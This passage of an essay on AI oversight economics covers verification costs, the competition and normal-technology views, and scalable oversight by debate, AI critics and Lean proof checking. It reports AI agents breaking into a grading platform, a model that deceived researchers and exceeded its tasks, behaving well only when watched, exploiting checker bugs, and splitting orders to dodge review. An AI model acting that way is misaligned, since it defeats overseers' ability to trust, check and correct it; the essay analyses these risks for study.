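| At first | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| After AI improves | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| After experience also falls | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the last row, AI does twice as much work as it did at first, but people can verify no more of it than before.

The measurability gap is only a rough guide to the danger. It compares two totals, so a task that only people can do can cancel out a task that nobody can check. If AI could do boxes, steel and pump design but not seals, the gap would be zero even though nobody could afford to check the designs. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and give m_A minus s_v, the last column of the table, as the amount of work that drives the risk. They still use the gap in the rest of the model because they expect AI eventually to be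 able to do nearly everything, at which point the two measures are the same.

### Harm that the firm doesn't pay for

The model counts AI work towards the economy's output only if people can verify it. Writing L_a for the total amount of work AI agents do and T_m for the time people spend on measurable work, the economy's capacity for measurable work is:

L_m = T_m + s_v × L_a

The unverified remainder can do harm, X_A:

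X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

The symbol τ stands for alignment, which runs from 0, when AI systems ignore what people want, to 1, when they pursue it perfectly. In this formula, s_v is the verifiable share of the work AI actually does, rather than of all tasks. In the example, that share is three quarters after AI improves and half after experience falls.

Catalini and colleagues call X_A a "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a cost that falls on somebody other than the person who causes it, as factory smoke does. This harm is harder to notice than smoke because it comes inside the product. They give the examples of software that passes every test but contains a hidden weakness, and of a tutoring program that keeps pupils happy by giving them the answers. Both look like good work until the feedback time has passed.

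A firm can have good reason to take this risk. Suppose an AI agent redesigns a seal, and a thorough check would cost the pump maker €20,000 and catch any fault. Without the check, the expected harm is €60,000, mostly from flooding at customers' plants, so society is better off if the firm checks. But if the firm would bear only a tenth of the harm, skipping the check saves it €20,000 and adds only €6,000 to its expected losses. It will check only if it bears more than a third of the harm.

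Even a pump maker without rivals would save the €20,000 by skipping the check, but competition strengthens this incentive. If buyers can't tell a checked design from an unchecked one, they will pay the same for both, and the firm that skips the check can undercut the one that doesn't. Economists call this a "lemons market", after the used-car trade, in which sellers of bad cars can drive out sellers of good ones. In the check-in game, boards gave up control to gain speed, and here they also do so because others bear part of the damage.

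Catalini and colleagues conclude that if firms bear none of the harm, their spending on checks will fall to the lowest feasible level. They derive this from a shortened profit formula that leaves out revenue. In their full formula, revenue depends on output, which rises with the share of work the firm can verify. Because checking earns the firm money, it would pay for some even if it bore none of the harm. The conclusion therefore holds where customers can't recognise unchecked work, but is much less secure where they can.

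They also assume that AI systems drift away from what people want when people don't check them. Alignment in the model settles at:

τ = T_nm / (T_nm + η × Δm)

T_nm is the share of their time people spend steering and checking, and η is how readily AI systems drift. The formula applies when the gap is positive; otherwise, alignment rises to 1. If T_nm is 0.2 and η is 0.5, alignment settles at about 0.67 when the gap is 0.2 and at 0.5 when the gap is 0.4. For every 100 units of AI work, the harm rises from about 8 to 25. The harm triples while the unverified share doubles because the unverified systems are also less aligned.

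The model assumes the drift without explaining how it would happen. Christiano left open whether training would teach AI systems to be honest or to cheat where nobody looks, and the model in effect assumes they would learn to cheat.

If the unverified work keeps growing, Catalini and colleagues expect a "hollow economy", in which measured activity grows rapidly while people get less and less of what they want. They see the property company Zillow as a small-scale precedent, because its pricing algorithm systematically overvalued houses until its home-buying business collapsed in 2021. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an article for MIT's business school, Catalini compares the hidden risk to a debt that will eventually come due.

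### Where future checkers would come from

People learn to check work mostly by doing it. A buyer who has ordered steel for ten years, and has seen some of it crack, knows what to look for in an agent's order. If AI takes over the junior jobs, nobody gets those ten years. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In their core model, experience changes each year by:

T_m + T_sim − d × S_nm

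T_sim is time spent on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience is lost, for instance as people retire. Experience stops changing when the gains equal the losses, at a level of (T_m + T_sim) / d.

Suppose people lose 5 percent of their experience a year, spend half their time on measurable work and do no simulated practice. Experience then settles at 0.5 / 0.05 = 10, as at the start of the worked example. If AI reduces measurable work to 0.3 of people's time, experience falls slowly towards 6. It is still above 9 after five years, and takes about 14 years to reach 8, the level at which the pump maker can no longer afford to check its seals. The savings on junior wages arrive immediately, so a manager who plans five years ahead would see little reason for concern.

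In the equation, people gain no experience from checking, even if they spend a whole career reviewing AI's work. This is hard to believe, and Catalini and colleagues themselves advise firms to train juniors through supervised verification. If an hour of reviewing taught as much as an hour of doing the work, moving people from doing to reviewing would not reduce their experience. The size of the problem therefore depends on how much people learn by reviewing, which the model does not estimate.

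Senior experts face the "codifier's curse". When a senior buyer rejects an agent's order and notes the reason, the firm can use that record to train the agent. This adds to the firm's private knowledge and lowers the cost to automate. Planning a factory costs exactly 100 to automate after AI improves, so even a slight increase in knowledge would bring the cost below the wage. AI would then do all five tasks, but experts with an experience of 6 could afford to check only two, leaving a gap of 0.6. Each task that AI takes over also removes work that a future expert could have learned from.

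The experts whom firms need as checkers face another prisoner's dilemma. As a group, they might do better to keep their knowledge to themselves. But a single buyer who refuses to write down her reasons gains little, because another buyer with similar knowledge will accept the pay.

### Too much to check, or too hard to understand?

According to Catalini and colleagues, the limit on safe delegation is verification bandwidth, the amount of work people have time to check, rather than comprehension. If AI produced 100 pump designs a day and an engineer needed two days to review each one, the firm would need 200 engineers to keep up, even if they understood every design completely.

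You don't always have to understand something to verify it, either. The firm could run a new pump it doesn't understand on a test bench for 1,000 hours and sell it if it works. Catalini and colleagues cite predicting protein structures and discovering mathematical proofs as cases where checking an answer is much easier than working out how the AI found it. They contrast these with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects.

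This separates them from Christiano, who thinks people lose control by judging AI by its results. An agent might design a pump that passes the bench test and fails soon afterwards, like the seals that lasted just over 90 days. The model partly allows for this, because once a check becomes a fixed test that a machine can run, Catalini and colleagues count it as part of the work and no longer as human verification. The human checker's job is to notice what the test misses, which requires knowing how pumps fail.

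Comprehension therefore re-enters the model as experience, S_nm, which makes checking easier. In some cases, even in mathematics, checking consists mostly of understanding the work. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, from August 2026, reports two assessments of a chapter containing OpenAI's proof of a geometric inequality. Neither assessment confirmed an error, but one called for major revision because several steps were too compressed for a reader to check fully. The audit lists the chapter as "verification incomplete". A computer can check a proof line by line if it is written in a formal language, but a person checking a proof written for human readers has to understand it.

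Catalini sometimes mixes the two ideas. In the Farsight interview, he describes the gap as the distance between what machines can produce and what people can "understand, audit, and stand behind", and says that people should still understand what they have delegated.

The distinction matters mainly because it affects what can be done. More engineers or a slower agent can make up for a shortage of time, but not for a design that no engineer can understand. Catalini and colleagues accept that some work cannot be verified, however much is spent, because its consequences take too long to appear or it is too complex for people. For such work, their view is much the same as the view that people cease to understand what AI systems do.

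### What the model assumes

The assumption that unverified work adds nothing to output is too strong. If an agent orders the right steel and nobody checks the order, the steel still arrives and the firm makes pumps from it. In the equations, even a perfectly aligned agent has zero output if nobody checks its work, although it does no harm.

The assumption is more reasonable where mistakes are very expensive. Suppose AI does 100 units of work, people verify 40, and 90 percent of the other 60 are good. That gives 94 good units, though the model counts only 40. If each of the six bad units destroys one unit of value, the total is 88. If each destroys 20, as a mistake that floods a plant might, the total is −26, and the firm would have done better to stop at the 40 it could verify. The model therefore greatly underestimates the value of unverified work on boxes, but it may be about right for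 pump designs.

The idea that checking stays tied to human time also needs qualifying, because sampling can let a fixed amount of human time cover a growing volume of routine work. Catalini and colleagues treat sampling as rationing, in which people check a shrinking fraction of the work. But the reliability of a sample depends mainly on its size and very little on the fraction it represents. If the pump maker checks 300 randomly chosen orders and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all orders are wrong, whether the agent placed 10,000 orders or 10 million. Sampling helps little against a rare disaster that 300 checks would probably miss, or against an agent that changes its behaviour after the checks.

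Firms could also have AI do the checking, which would become cheaper as computing power grows, but Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems with the same blind spots would create false confidence. *Theory Slop*, a critical blog post drafted with AI assistance, argues that the model is inconsistent on this point, because AI with the judgement the paper predicts should not need human checkers. The objection has some merit against the paper's boldest forecasts. But an AI system can be able to judge a design and still pursue something other than what its user wants, and a user who can't check its work has no way to know.

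The same post argues that signing off on unchecked work would be ruinous for lawyers, doctors and engineers, who already risk their licences by doing so. Catalini and colleagues largely agree about such fields. They expect firms to pay for expert checks where failure is expensive for the firm, and to skip them where the harm is spread across many people or the penalties are weak. They disagree with the post about how much of the economy resembles these fields.

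Whether a loss of experience raises the cost of checking also depends on how wages change. In the worked example, the cost rises because the wage stays at 100. Elsewhere in the paper, experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so the best experts become too expensive to use. If a wage grew with the square of experience, for example, an expert with an experience of 10 would charge 80 to check the seals and one with an experience of 6 would charge only 48, so a loss of experience would make checking cheaper. Scarcity might instead push wages up as experts disappear, which would make the problem worse than in the example.

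Catalini and colleagues derive all of these results from equations they chose, and they don't estimate the entropy of a task, the experience of a workforce or the size of the gap in any real industry. They keep the wage, the checking budget and the growth of computing power outside the core model, and leave the full formal treatment of several extensions to a later version. They cite evidence that fits parts of the theory, such as a 16 percent relative fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, but that figure can't show whether fewer people will be able to check AI's work in 2040.

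*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models an economy in which machines generate ideas and the cost of picking out the good ones rises as ideas multiply. If that cost outweighs the flow of new ideas, knowledge stagnates or shrinks. If the flow is stronger, growth accelerates without limit. Growth is steady only when the two exactly balance. Expensive checking can therefore be compatible with either stagnation or explosive growth, depending on numbers that nobody has measured.

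### If checking grows as well

Catalini and colleagues do not think the hollow economy is inevitable. They describe an "augmented economy", in which people's capacity to verify grows along with AI. One person could then accomplish as much as a start-up does today, and governments could offer expert medical diagnosis and individual teaching to everyone at very low cost. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reads their paper as concluding that people's ability to control and benefit from a machine-run economy will depend on how much effort they put into monitoring and verification (Clark 2026, *Import AI 447*).

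In the worked example, suppose experience has fallen to 6, and the pump maker buys monitoring tools that halve every feedback time by exposing mistakes sooner. Checking the seals now costs 67 instead of 133, so people can afford it again, and the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. If experience also recovers to 10, checking a pump design costs 75, and people can verify all four tasks that AI does. The gap is then zero, and the verifiable share is 0.8, twice what it was before AI improved.

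If measurable work takes up only 0.3 of people's time, they would have to spend another 0.2 on simulated practice, as pilots do in flight simulators, to bring experience back to 10. AI might make this practice more efficient by compressing years of work experience into months, according to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026). But if an hour in the simulator taught only half as much as an hour of real work, people would need to spend 0.4 of their time there. *Theory Slop* points out that trainees on the job also learn a profession's norms and what it is like to be accountable for a mistake, which a simulator may not teach.

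Catalini and colleagues recognise that simulated practice can bring people up to the frontier of current knowledge but not beyond it, because AI can also do any task that a computer can simulate perfectly. Such practice would therefore help least with the unfamiliar cases in which human checkers matter most.

Their other proposals don't require people to check more. One is "graceful degradation", designing an agent to fall back on a cautious default when nobody can verify its choice. A purchasing agent might reorder from the usual supplier instead of trying a cheaper one. Another is to limit AI work to what people can check. If the pump maker will tolerate 10 units of harm and its systems have an alignment of 0.5, it can deploy 40 units of AI work when half of that work is unverified, or 80 when a quarter is. Under this rule, better checking lets the firm automate more, so the firm has a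 reason to pay for it.

Farsight raised an obvious objection with Catalini, that tools for checking AI are also technology that somebody has to check. He accepted that new tools bring new risks, and compared a good tool to a cockpit, which summarises an aircraft's behaviour and draws the pilot's attention to anything unusual. He would also add shared records of failures and near misses, and make firms pay for the risks they create. The cockpit comparison works best if the summary is reliable. Engineers have spent decades learning which instruments a pilot needs, while a tool that summarises an AI agent's work might leave out a crucial detail.

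Catalini puts his hopes in more checking partly because he doubts that anyone can hold back automation. He told Murray that limits allowing AI only to assist people are unlikely to survive competitive pressure. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a talk for a California state senator's town hall, Wu (2026) called for public funding of shared incident registries and audit trails, liability for unchecked output, and apprenticeships in verification.

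Competition also discourages these remedies. A record of how a seal failed is useful to every pump maker, even those that did not contribute to it, so each firm has an incentive to let others pay for it. And if the pump maker uses a fifth of its engineers' time to train them to check AI-generated designs, a rival that does no such training can offer those engineers a higher salary.

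## The view that businesses have their own reasons to keep people in charge

A rival that trains nobody to check AI's work can outbid the pump maker for its engineers, but it also bears the losses from its agents' mistakes. If they order the wrong alloy or promise a delivery date that the factory can't meet, the rival pays for the scrap and may lose the customer. Some researchers think such costs, with some help from regulators, will usually lead firms to keep control of their AI systems.

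The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and think this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

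### Adoption at the speed of organisations

A new AI model can appear overnight, but developers then have to build products with it, and firms have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factories gained much from it only after their owners rearranged them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The pump maker might likewise install an AI purchasing agent in an afternoon, then take two years to find out how much only its senior buyer knows about its suppliers.

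Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to help make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, partly because complex models are hard to test. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the company's tests it was partly predicting cases that doctors already knew about.

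Slow adoption gives firms time to notice such failures, but it doesn't guarantee that people will still be in charge once adoption is complete. Factories were slow to electrify, but they eventually did. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a separate argument about control to support the view that people will stay in charge.

### Why loose control would be bad business

They agree with the competition view that most of the benefit of automation disappears if a person has to approve every action, so they expect the approver to become a rubber stamp or the firm to lose out to a less safe rival. But they regard this "human in the loop" arrangement as an extreme form of human oversight, with many milder alternatives available. The pump maker could give its agent access only to the purchasing account, keep every order cancellable for a day, install a "circuit breaker" that stops all buying if spending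 suddenly doubles, and audit a sample of orders each month. The buyer would no longer approve orders, but she could still stop or correct the agent.

These methods do more to preserve people's control than their understanding. A circuit breaker works even if nobody knows why the agent started to overspend. The argument is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that firms will give up control. Even if it is correct, people may still come to understand less of what their systems do.

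Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to be controlling AI and specifying what it should do. Factory work has already changed in this way, from manual labour to monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. Firms will always be tempted to remove the people overseeing AI and let it do larger jobs from start to finish, which makes the systems harder to follow and control. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks will hold firms back, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense".

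Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to extend trust gradually. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them, and its owner shuts it down long before giving it anything important to do. Hendrycks expects firms to eventually remove their checks as this trust builds. The two sides disagree about how well good behaviour on small tasks predicts behaviour on large ones. It is a poor predictor if a system behaves well only while people are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem, and argue that developers have the advantage because they can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception.

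### Self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of competition rewarding caution is the self-driving car industry. By their account, Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had worse results, while Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax. When they wrote, Waymo was ahead, Cruise was about to close and Uber had sold its unit. Tesla, which critics accused of using customers as testers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and it was not yet clear how it would fare. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety contributed to these differences in success.

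Four companies are a small sample, and competition did not produce this result by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation played only a small part, but also that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. The example therefore shows that caution can help a company compete when a regulator can take a careless rival off the road. It also helps that a crash is visible immediately and everybody knows which company's car it was.

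### Damage that comes late or falls on others

Neither condition holds for social media, which Narayanan and Kapoor give as a counterexample to their own argument. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and the companies arguably neglected safety. Researchers still disagree about how much harm these algorithms do, so a company is unlikely to lose customers or a lawsuit over that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

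If the pump maker's AI agent orders the wrong steel, the company finds out within days and pays for the mistake. But a customer whose plant floods years later may never trace the damage to the agent's choice of seal.

A firm that eventually pays in full for skipping checks can still do a lot of damage to its competitors first. Suppose a rival of the pump maker saves €200,000 a year by not checking its seals, and after three years they begin to fail, at a cost of €1 million. The rival ends up €400,000 worse off, but for three years it could undercut the pump maker, which may have closed by the time the first seal fails.

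Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat operators, mines and meatpackers competed by neglecting safety, because consumers and workers could not easily judge it and others suffered the harm. In their account, these races ended once regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. They accept that this might not be enough for a company so large that its failure would do enormous damage, and would rather prevent companies from becoming that large. These replies rely less on firms' own interests and more on the law, which a later section examines.

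### When the better predictor should not decide

A firm can have a reason to leave a decision with a person even if AI would do no harm. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that must give the final say to either an employee or an AI system. The AI chooses the best option for the firm whenever it can identify that option. The employee has slightly different preferences and has to make an effort to learn about the options.

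Suppose the pump maker wants a new seal supplier. The best supplier for the firm is worth 100 to it, and the buyer's favourite, who is easier to deal with, is worth 90. If nobody finds out which supplier is which, the firm stays with its present one and gains nothing. The AI has a 70 percent chance of finding out. The buyer's chance, e, depends on how hard she works. She values her own favourite at 60 and the firm's best supplier at 30. Her effort lowers her payoff by 50 × e², so each further increase in e is harder than the last.

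If the buyer has the final say and her research succeeds, she gains 60. If it fails, she can still follow the AI's recommendation when it has one, which is worth 0.7 × 30 = 21 to her on average. Success is therefore worth 39 more to her than failure, and with these effort costs she works hard enough to have a 39 percent chance of success.

If the AI has the final say, her research matters only in the 30 percent of cases in which the AI finds nothing. The research is therefore worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 to her, and she works only until she has an 18 percent chance of finding something. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel".

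The firm's expected gain is 0.39 × 90 + 0.61 × 0.7 × 100 = 77.8 if the buyer decides, and 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.18 × 90 = 74.9 if the AI does.

| Arrangement | Buyer's chance of finding out | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer without AI | 60% | 54.0 |
| AI without a buyer | None | 70.0 |
| AI decides, buyer can report what she finds | 18% | 74.9 |
| Buyer decides, AI can report what it finds | 39% | 77.8 |

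The AI is better than the buyer at finding out about suppliers in every row, but the firm does best when she decides. This is entirely because she works less when the AI decides. If she still worked enough to have a 39 percent chance of finding out, letting the AI decide would bring the firm 80.5, more than any other arrangement. Athey told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs.

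In the model, if people's effort falls sharply as AI improves, a firm might deliberately use a less reliable AI system to keep its staff alert. It might even choose one biased towards options the staff dislike, so that they work harder to avoid having to follow it.

The result gives only limited support to the view that people will stay in charge, because the result weakens as AI improves. In the example, the AI should decide once its chance of finding out exceeds 87.5 percent. More generally, the AI should always decide once that chance is at least as high as the ratio of what the buyer's favourite is worth to the firm to what the best option is worth. In the example, this ratio is 90 percent.

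The model also assumes that the firm employs the buyer in either case. She raises the firm's gain from 70 to 77.8, so if she costs more than 7.8 per decision, the firm does better to let the AI work alone. The model leaves out the speed and volume that make delegation attractive in the competition view. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Narayanan himself and the economist Gabriel Unger partly blame economic incentives for AI research's bias towards automation, although they think some attempts to automate all human labour are technically and economically unpromising.

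### Faster progress and weaker precautions

*AI as Normal Technology* assumed that companies would take basic precautions with their own systems. In 2026, during an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. They conceded that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

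This concession weakens their argument considerably. OpenAI had the expertise to control its agents and a reputation to protect, but still did not take adequate precautions. Slow adoption did not prevent the damage either, because the agents caused it before any customer had to adopt them. Their original essay concentrated on deployment, and they now admit that it paid too little attention to the risks of development and testing.

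They reply that people discovered the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and that even this relatively small harm provoked a fierce public reaction. They see this as support for their expectation that dangers will develop gradually enough for people to respond. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and call for investment in better methods of control and for standards that require companies to use them.

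*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, questions whether a gradual start is reassuring, because AI's effects may arrive slowly at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. He takes that possibility seriously, but thinks nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

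### OpenAI holds back a model

Two weeks after Kapoor and Narayanan published their concession, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. The company had planned to launch it in October 2026, but its researchers raised concerns during internal testing (CNA 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

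The case fits the claim that poorly controlled AI is bad business. People expected the new model to be much better at working without human help, which is worth little to a customer if the model ignores the limits of its task. But the case concerns OpenAI's decision about whether to release a model, rather than a customer's decision about whether to let one act without approval. A pump maker that wanted to delegate its purchasing could still use a model already on sale.

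OpenAI may also have lost less by holding back than it seems. Gangwar notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before. The choice would have been harder for a company whose only current product had failed its tests.

### What this view predicts

Under both views, people would stop approving individual actions, so a fall in approvals would not show which is right. If firms have good business reasons to keep control, the pump maker would spend more on monitoring and auditing as it delegates more, and employ more people to do this work. If the competition view is right, it would cut monitoring and auditing too, wherever they slow it down and its rivals have cut theirs.

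In the check-in game, a board that keeps its meetings loses customers to one that drops them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that where failures appear quickly and are easy to trace, careful firms would instead take customers from careless ones, as Waymo did. It also implies that a firm would take some decisions back from its agents after an expensive failure, even if its rivals did not, and that human control would be loosest in businesses that resemble social media.

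The model of Athey and colleagues also predicts that firms will leave some decisions with people even where AI is more accurate, provided those people can still find out things the AI would miss. A firm that handed over every decision as soon as AI outperformed its staff would count against this prediction, unless savings in wages or time explained the choice.

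## The view that AI systems can check what people cannot follow

A firm that delegates decisions because AI outperforms its staff may end up with nobody who can follow those decisions. Some researchers don't think this is a problem in itself, because they expect other AI systems, or much simpler programs, to do most of the checking, so that a little human judgement is enough to oversee a lot of AI work.

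### Relying on things we don't understand

In his 2023 talk, Christiano did not treat this lack of understanding as bad in itself, since most people already live among systems they can't explain. He compared a data centre to a living organism. It recovers from damage, and he has some sense of what it is for without knowing how it works.

The pump maker's owner already relies on many things she can't follow. She doesn't know how the mill controls the carbon in its steel, how her bank clears a payment or why her engineers chose a particular bearing. She can run the firm anyway because other people understand these things, and because laboratories, auditors and courts catch many mistakes.

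If nobody understands how an AI agent chooses suppliers, people depend more heavily on whatever catches the agent's mistakes. If other AI systems do most of that checking, as Christiano expects, people have to trust those systems.

### How AI reviewers stretch human judgement

Researchers in "scalable oversight" look for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One method is to have an AI critic look for faults in another system's work. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system. A third is to have an AI monitor watch an agent as it works and flag anything that looks wrong. Monitoring depends on the agent's reasoning and actions still revealing enough to judge by.

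Suppose an AI agent calculates the cost of a new pump in 1,024 steps, each of which uses the result of the one before. A critic repeats the calculation and gets a different total. The two systems compare their results at step 512 to find which half of the calculation contains the first disagreement. Halving the range ten times leaves a single step, where both systems started with the same number but got different results. An engineer can check that step in a minute and find out which system got it wrong, without reading the other 1,023.

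Theorists have worked out when such methods are certain to succeed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes protocols in which an efficient algorithm checks claims and needs only a few human judgements to catch a wrong one. The proofs define correctness by those judgements, so they offer no protection if the person judges badly.

Experiments have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of these judges started with a false belief. Their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent after they read a debate between two copies of an AI model, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one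 answer. Groups of judges did best, reaching 65 percent by weighted vote.

Debate therefore helped, but guessing between two statements would give 50 percent accuracy. The pump maker would not approve a design based on the verdict of a judge who is right 58 percent of the time. When weaker AI models replaced the human judges, debate did not reliably help. One model's accuracy rose from about 85 to 90 percent with debate, while another's fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though the fall could be due to chance.

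An AI critic helps a judge most when it is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong AI model solved coding and logic problems, a critic assessed each solution, and a weaker model acted as judge, deciding whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Further argument between the two sides did not measurably improve the results, so a single independent critique may provide most of the benefit with less computation.

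*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Elasky and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which AI systems work together to reduce a dispute to simpler points that a judge can check. It reports that the method raised weaker judges' accuracy by 12.9 percent on average. But it also cites an earlier study of four oversight games, including debate, all of which worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

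### A proof too long to read

The best example of checking without understanding comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 26 working years to read it.

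*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have so many steps that a computer generally checks them. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this, and no proof counts until the kernel accepts it, as *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains. A mathematician who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the proof's author, whether human or AI.

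The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after the release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

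Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and results on which the theorems depend and found no errors. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the same kernel on the full proof in less than 28 minutes. Within a week, Rubinstein had also confirmed a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which six kernels accepted.

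Mathematicians knew that the proof was right well before they could explain why it works. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

They could do this because they had an exact statement of the goal and a checker that did not depend on the author. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the code, shows that the whole claim is contained in two of the 175,187 files. A person has to understand that claim, because a computer can't check whether it is the one people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater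 than 2. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a careless version of the statement is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

Some goals are much harder to state. According to Xena, stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. A valid proof can also prove something other than the headline result. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

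Proof checkers can have bugs too. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding software bugs, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. Breitner responded by writing a checker, con-leche, that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof.

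### Which business decisions could be checked this way

Few of the pump maker's decisions have both an exact goal and an independent checker, but parts of many do.

| Decision | What the firm can state exactly | What can check it | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice | The invoice matches the order and the delivery | A short program | Very little |
| Buying steel | The grade, weight and delivery date | A laboratory and a scale | Whether a better deal was available |
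| Choosing a seal | It holds pressure for 1,000 hours | A test bench | Whether it will last ten years at a customer's plant |
| Siting a factory | The budget and the legal limits | An accountant and a lawyer | Whether the site is a good one |

The exact checks are useful. A short program can block any order that exceeds the budget or goes to a supplier without a valid certificate, however strange the agent's reasoning is. But its rules can fail to capture what was intended, as in the careless version of Fermat's theorem. For example, an agent can split a large order so that neither half triggers review.

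The right-hand column grows as decisions become more important. Catalini and colleagues name corporate strategy and venture capital as fields too expensive to audit, because the consequences take years to appear. Such work is also easy to fake, since an agent can produce good quarterly figures and persuasive arguments in the meantime. The pump maker has no equivalent of the Lean kernel for these decisions and would have to rely on AI reviewers that use judgement.

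### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Suppose the pump maker's purchasing agent places 1,000 faulty orders a year, and two AI reviewers each miss 10 percent of them. The first reviewer lets 100 through. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, it catches 90 of those, and only 10 faulty orders get past both. If both reviewers miss the same orders, the second catches none of the 100 and adds nothing, even though its own miss rate is still 10 percent.

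Most real cases lie in between. If r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, the share that slips past both is:

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09r

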